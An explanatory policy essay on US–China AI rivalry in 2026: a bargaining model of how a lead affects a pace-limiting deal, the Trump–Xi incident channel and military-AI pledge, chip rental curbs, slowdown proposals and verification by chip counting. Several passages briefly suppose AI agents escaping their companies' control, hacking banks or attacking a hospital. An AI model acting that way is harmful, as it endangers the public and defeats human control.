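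This was part of a wider complaint about Washington. Klein said he was no dove, but he wasn't convinced that increasingly harsh policies toward China were working, or that anyone was evaluating them. He especially disliked it when politicians could no longer voice an opinion even though there wasn't good evidence against it. The AI race was one example, as he had suggested in his interview with Ben Buchanan earlier that year.

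Klein called his own views on China "quite weak", and Schneider pushed back on them. Schneider saw at least a 25 percent chance that China's government would be Leninist and expansionary in the coming decades, and complained that Klein's show leaned toward a small minority of China experts. Klein answered that he didn't want China to reshape the world either. An expansionist government would be a bad partner in any deal that relied on trust, but even that government wouldn't want an AI agent breaking into China's banks. When Klein interviewed Helen Toner in August 2026, he worried about agents that companies fail to control, a danger that exists whichever country is ahead.

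In a 2026 Noahpinion post on America's lead, Smith argued that a large, lasting lead for either country might upset the balance of power, because hacking has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction. If China had much better models, he wrote, it might erase the savings of millions of Americans. The United States couldn't hack back because the same models would defend China, and launching nuclear weapons in reply would be absurd.

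But Smith also thinks the two countries share an interest in strict safeguards against catastrophes such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and perhaps in regulating the pace of development. Because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party seeks power, he expects it to agree to such measures only if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. He concludes that even people who want cooperation should want to protect the American lead.

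The two positions are partly compatible. Klein doesn't ask the United States to give up its lead, and Smith doesn't say it should skip safety tests to keep it. A government could protect its lead by denying China chips and still make its own companies test their models. Klein and Smith disagree about what to do first. Smith would secure the lead and then seek cooperation, whereas Klein worries about what the two governments will neglect while each tries to secure a lead.

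### How a lead changes the bargain

Suppose the two governments are considering a joint limit on the pace of frontier AI. Both would gain from a lower risk of disaster. The limit would also cost the United States part of the advantage its lead brings, and China would be better off by the same amount. In symbols:

American gain = S − kA

Chinese gain = S + kA

S is each country's gain in safety, A is the value of the American lead, and k is the share of that value the limit would remove. In the table, S is 10, in arbitrary units.

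| Value of the lead (A) | US gain, strict limit (k = 1) | China's gain, strict limit | US gain, mild limit (k = 0.2) | China's gain, mild limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| 15 | −5 | 25 | 7 | 13 |

A bigger lead makes a strict limit more attractive to China, as Smith expects, but less attractive to the United States, which would refuse once its lead was worth more than 10. A mild limit still benefits both countries in every row.

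Smith's mechanism works best when China is the reluctant party. Suppose Chinese leaders distrust American promises so much that, without an American lead, a strict limit would leave them 3 units worse off. They would sign only if the lead were worth more than 3 units, and Washington would sign only if the lead were worth less than 10. A lead between those values makes agreement possible, but a lead worth more than 10 prevents it.

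A lead can also make the leader more willing to sign an agreement. In a close race, a rival that secretly broke the agreement for a few months might take first place, whereas a country well ahead could discover the cheating and still be in front. That supports Smith, although it gives Washington a reason to want a moderate lead rather than an overwhelming one.

His argument is weaker if China expects to catch up, because a joint limit would then keep it in second place. Huawei's recent progress may well persuade Beijing that the lead is temporary. China could also offer something in return for a limit, such as a secure supply of rare earths, because the two countries together gain 20 units in every row.

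Neither government can be sure how big the lead is, partly because companies keep their best models private. Smith's post compares Anthropic's Mythos 5 with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, using Z.ai's own figures. The Chinese model did slightly better at finding and confirming security flaws, scoring 84.5 percent to 83.8, but much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent to 78.0. Nobody had independently verified those results. Smith adds that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January and released a preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3. He also notes that Anthropic has said it has better models internally. A Chinese official who looked only at released models would underestimate A, and might reject a deal he would accept if he knew more.

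Smith suspects that Z.ai, as a follower, had far fewer of the security concerns that led Anthropic to delay Mythos. When only the leader waits, it loses some of its lead. If both countries required the same tests before release, the United States would lose much less of its lead by being careful. An American government that would reject any limit on development might therefore accept a testing agreement.

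### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, their officials held talks in New York about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, put the next round in November. The two governments' accounts were similar, although the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "artificial intelligence".

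Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, has described a use for the channel. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it's unclear how one government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes both him and Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

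The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and put the lead at one to two years. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also refused to share more of the technology because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

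These remarks roughly match the table's prediction for a leader with a large lead. The United States gives up almost none of its advantage through the incident channel, so k is near zero and both sides gain. It would give up much more by slowing down or sharing research, and Trump cited the lead itself as his reason to refuse. This evidence suggests that being comfortably ahead removed American interest in cooperating on the pace of development, which Smith thought a lead might make possible.

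Some evidence also supports Smith. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI. A president who feared that China was about to overtake the United States might have refused even a hotline. But Chan also thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right, the lead makes it easier to start talks but doesn't make a binding limit more likely.

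Trump isn't a clean test of either theory, because he may not think a limit would make America much safer. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. If he sees little safety benefit in a limit, S in the formula is small for him, and even a small lead would make him refuse a strict limit. A president who feared AI as much as Smith does might accept one with the same lead.

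### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced curbs on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Scott Bessent's Treasury Department had helped direct that rule, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. The same official was therefore involved in both the talks and much of the pressure on China.

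Beijing threatened countermeasures on November 17 but went ahead with the meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. China's account of the talks called for the two countries to manage AI risks together and keep the technology under human control. It didn't mention chip exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Xi said the countries should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve at once, which NDTV read as a veiled reference to the new measures.

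The rule didn't stop China from talking about AI safety. It is harder to judge whether the rule made China more willing to talk, because Beijing had other reasons to stay friendly. The trade truce was due to expire on January 10, and the two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls, since others in Washington wanted harsher ones. The Democrats had gained seats in Congress, and analysts expected them to press for tougher chip rules from January. China may have kept talking because it feared more controls, which would support the idea of chips as leverage. So far, the talks have produced a polite tone and some general language about safety.

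On November 20 Bessent gave CNBC a more specific result. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the promise. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they would also need to decide which military actions count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

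Bessent's claim that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition" is doubtful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. Waiting for a human takes time, so each side would have a reason to leave fewer decisions to people if it thought the other was doing so. Liao also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure might follow the machine's recommendation. An officer who approved every recommendation would still satisfy the promise as Bessent worded it. Klein's worry about both countries disregarding other concerns seems well founded here.

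In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump sounded less consistent. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the White House he announced "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). These statements can be consistent if he accepts modest rules agreed with Xi but rejects a global regulator. He hasn't said what the modest rules would be.

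### The dialogue planned for November 27

The governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Taiwanese news site counts the September talks, which Bessent led with Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. Whether the second round took place on schedule, and with what result, is unconfirmed.

The plans for the November talks were more ambitious than the summit statements. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes three subjects. The first was a common way to classify AI risks, so that both countries would agree on what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for the incident channel, covering which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to. Third, China wanted other countries to have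 more say. Trump might well dislike the third, but he would give up little by agreeing to the first two.

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Pre-release testing is where an agreement with China would overlap most with the domestic rules that abundance writers argue about. Three days before the scheduled talks, Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticized the "Regulation Sacrifice", wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to discuss AI risks, and that the next thing worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

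Exchanging best practices would not require anyone to follow them, but it would help address the political focus of China's security assessments for chatbots. If Chinese assessors adopted a good test for whether a model can help someone make a virus, they could add it to the assessments companies already go through. The United States has no comparable law, so an American negotiator who asked China for mandatory testing would have to explain why American companies could still decline it.

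### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published the most detailed proposal for a deal on the pace of AI development. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes its main step as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, within a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, wanted companies to disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

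That much openness would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also weaken the leader's advantage. A Chinese lab could learn training methods from the disclosures instead of having to discover them itself. In the formula, verification raises k. When Trump refuses to "open it up", he is rejecting almost exactly this kind of arrangement, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge that governments probably won't listen.

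James Pethokoukis, an outside commentator, objected to the plan in his newsletter Faster, Please! In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he compared the US–China deal to the call for an AI pause in early 2023. He accepts that superintelligence could arrive and thinks people should prepare for its effects. His main complaint was about the scenario's economics. Output grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. An economy that doubled every year for five years would become 32 times as large. He thinks public opposition alone would prevent that, and that one absurd premise is a reason to doubt the rest.

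His criticism of the forecast is reasonable, but it only slightly weakens the case for an agreement. The reasons to slow down are the risks of losing control of AI and of one country or company gaining too much power from it, and neither risk requires the economy to double every year. Even if political resistance slowed growth as much as he expects, a rogue agent could still attack a hospital. He might reply that slower change gives society more time to prepare without a treaty, which is true of jobs but less true of hacking.

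Pethokoukis also worries about slowing down alone. He wrote in the same issue that New York's year-long moratorium on very large data centers would delight Chinese AI companies. But his guest that week, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, said he would probably prefer that AI start building its own successors in ten years rather than three or four. Mallaby thought that Google DeepMind could close tomorrow without slowing the field much, because many other labs in China and the West would carry on. That is an argument for an agreement, since no single company can delay the field much on its own.

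The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for less than the AI Futures plan. It called for companies and governments to gain the ability to slow frontier AI later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, who signed it, said in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On that understanding, the letter poses little risk to the American lead. If AI begins to improve itself and progress becomes extremely fast, American companies could slow down and still move faster than Chinese companies do now, though a Chinese lab that reached the same stage and didn't slow down could overtake them.

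Samuel Hammond, whom Steven Teles places on the right of the abundance movement, offered a long defense of pacing. He thinks several American companies are close to automating AI research completely and feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with one another and "to a lesser extent" with China, in which each keeps going because the others will. He suggested an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which would let companies coordinate with some protection from antitrust law. They would pay for independent testing, report incidents, monitor their own use of models and follow a common procedure for delays. In his view, the "China question" would have to wait until the companies had solved the problem at home.

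Starting at home has a practical advantage, because Washington can't credibly offer China a joint slowdown if it has no way to slow its own companies. The hard part is the period between gaining that power and reaching a deal with China. Hammond expects automated research to produce, at least every 24 hours, a leap in ability that previously took three to six months. If he is anywhere near right, a four-month lead would be worth far more than it is now. China would have a very strong reason to want a joint limit. The United States would be more tempted to press on, but it would also have more to fear from an accident. Whether it still wanted a deal would depend on whether that fear grew faster than the temptation, and Hammond's forecast doesn't settle that.

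Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, disputes that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by continuing whatever the others do. Irving thinks frontier development has become so dangerous that a lab should stop even if the others don't, and that one lab's stopping would make it easier for the rest to follow. By the same reasoning, the United States wouldn't need to wait for China. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to go that far but had become less sure. The argument depends on how dangerous the next models are, and a government that shares Trump's view of AI will reject it.

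Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies first, then having the industry coordinate on its pace, and then having countries cooperate globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Like Hammond, Amodei begins with steps that don't need China's consent. Six days after the essay, Smith, an abundance writer, made remarks on slower development that give pacing some support, though they don't endorse a particular treaty.

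### Chips as leverage, evidence and grievance

Chip controls could help with an agreement by giving Washington something to trade. It could offer to sell or rent more chips to China if Beijing accepted limits on dangerous models. But Beijing would have no reason to make concessions if it thought the controls would stay whatever it did, or if it thought it could wait for Trump to sell it better chips anyway, as he suggested he might do with Blackwell chips in two or three years.

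The H200 gives the United States little to bargain with, because China has bought so few. Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders. Chipmaking machines and access to rented Blackwells are worth more to Chinese companies. But the more valuable the offer, the more of its lead the United States would give up. The Trump administration hasn't publicly proposed any such exchange, and Bessent said he expected no change in its policy on Nvidia's exports.

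Chips could also help each country check what the other is doing, because a large training run needs a great many of them working together, while a training method fits on a laptop. About 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could look for data centers of that size, count the chips and check their electricity use without learning how a company trains its models. The leader would give up much less than under the AI Futures Project's near-total openness. These inspections would become less reliable as better techniques allowed companies to train dangerous models with fewer chips or spread the work across many small sites.

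The export rules already produce some of the information an agreement would need, since suppliers have to find out who will use the chips. An agreement could build on that with chips that report their location. But Chinese officials reportedly fear hidden vulnerabilities in American chips, and a chip that sends its location to a foreign government would confirm their suspicions. They would probably want equal access to American data centers, which Washington would find just as hard to accept.

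The controls also damage trust more generally. As Yglesias warned in 2022, they make even sincere American proposals look suspicious to Beijing. American officials can't easily convince Beijing that they want to limit AI for everyone's safety when they're also limiting China's chips to stay ahead. Trump has since voiced the same suspicion about China, saying that it wanted to stop American progress. Each government can easily interpret a joint slowdown as a trick that favors its rival.

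Still, dropping the controls would not necessarily produce an agreement. China would have more compute and less reason to accept a limit, and the United States would have less to offer. It might be better for Washington to say in advance which controls it would relax, by how much, and in return for what. Beijing could then treat the controls as terms it can meet, and Washington would find out whether China, which has called for human control of AI, would also accept inspections.

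Counting chips may work only for a limited time. Washington has some record of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or rent legally, but none of the chips Huawei makes. On rough figures for 2026, Chinese companies may have got more computing power from rented American chips than from all of China's chipmakers. If the November rule pushes those companies toward Huawei, Washington will know less about how much computing power they have, and any future agreement will depend more on inspections inside China.
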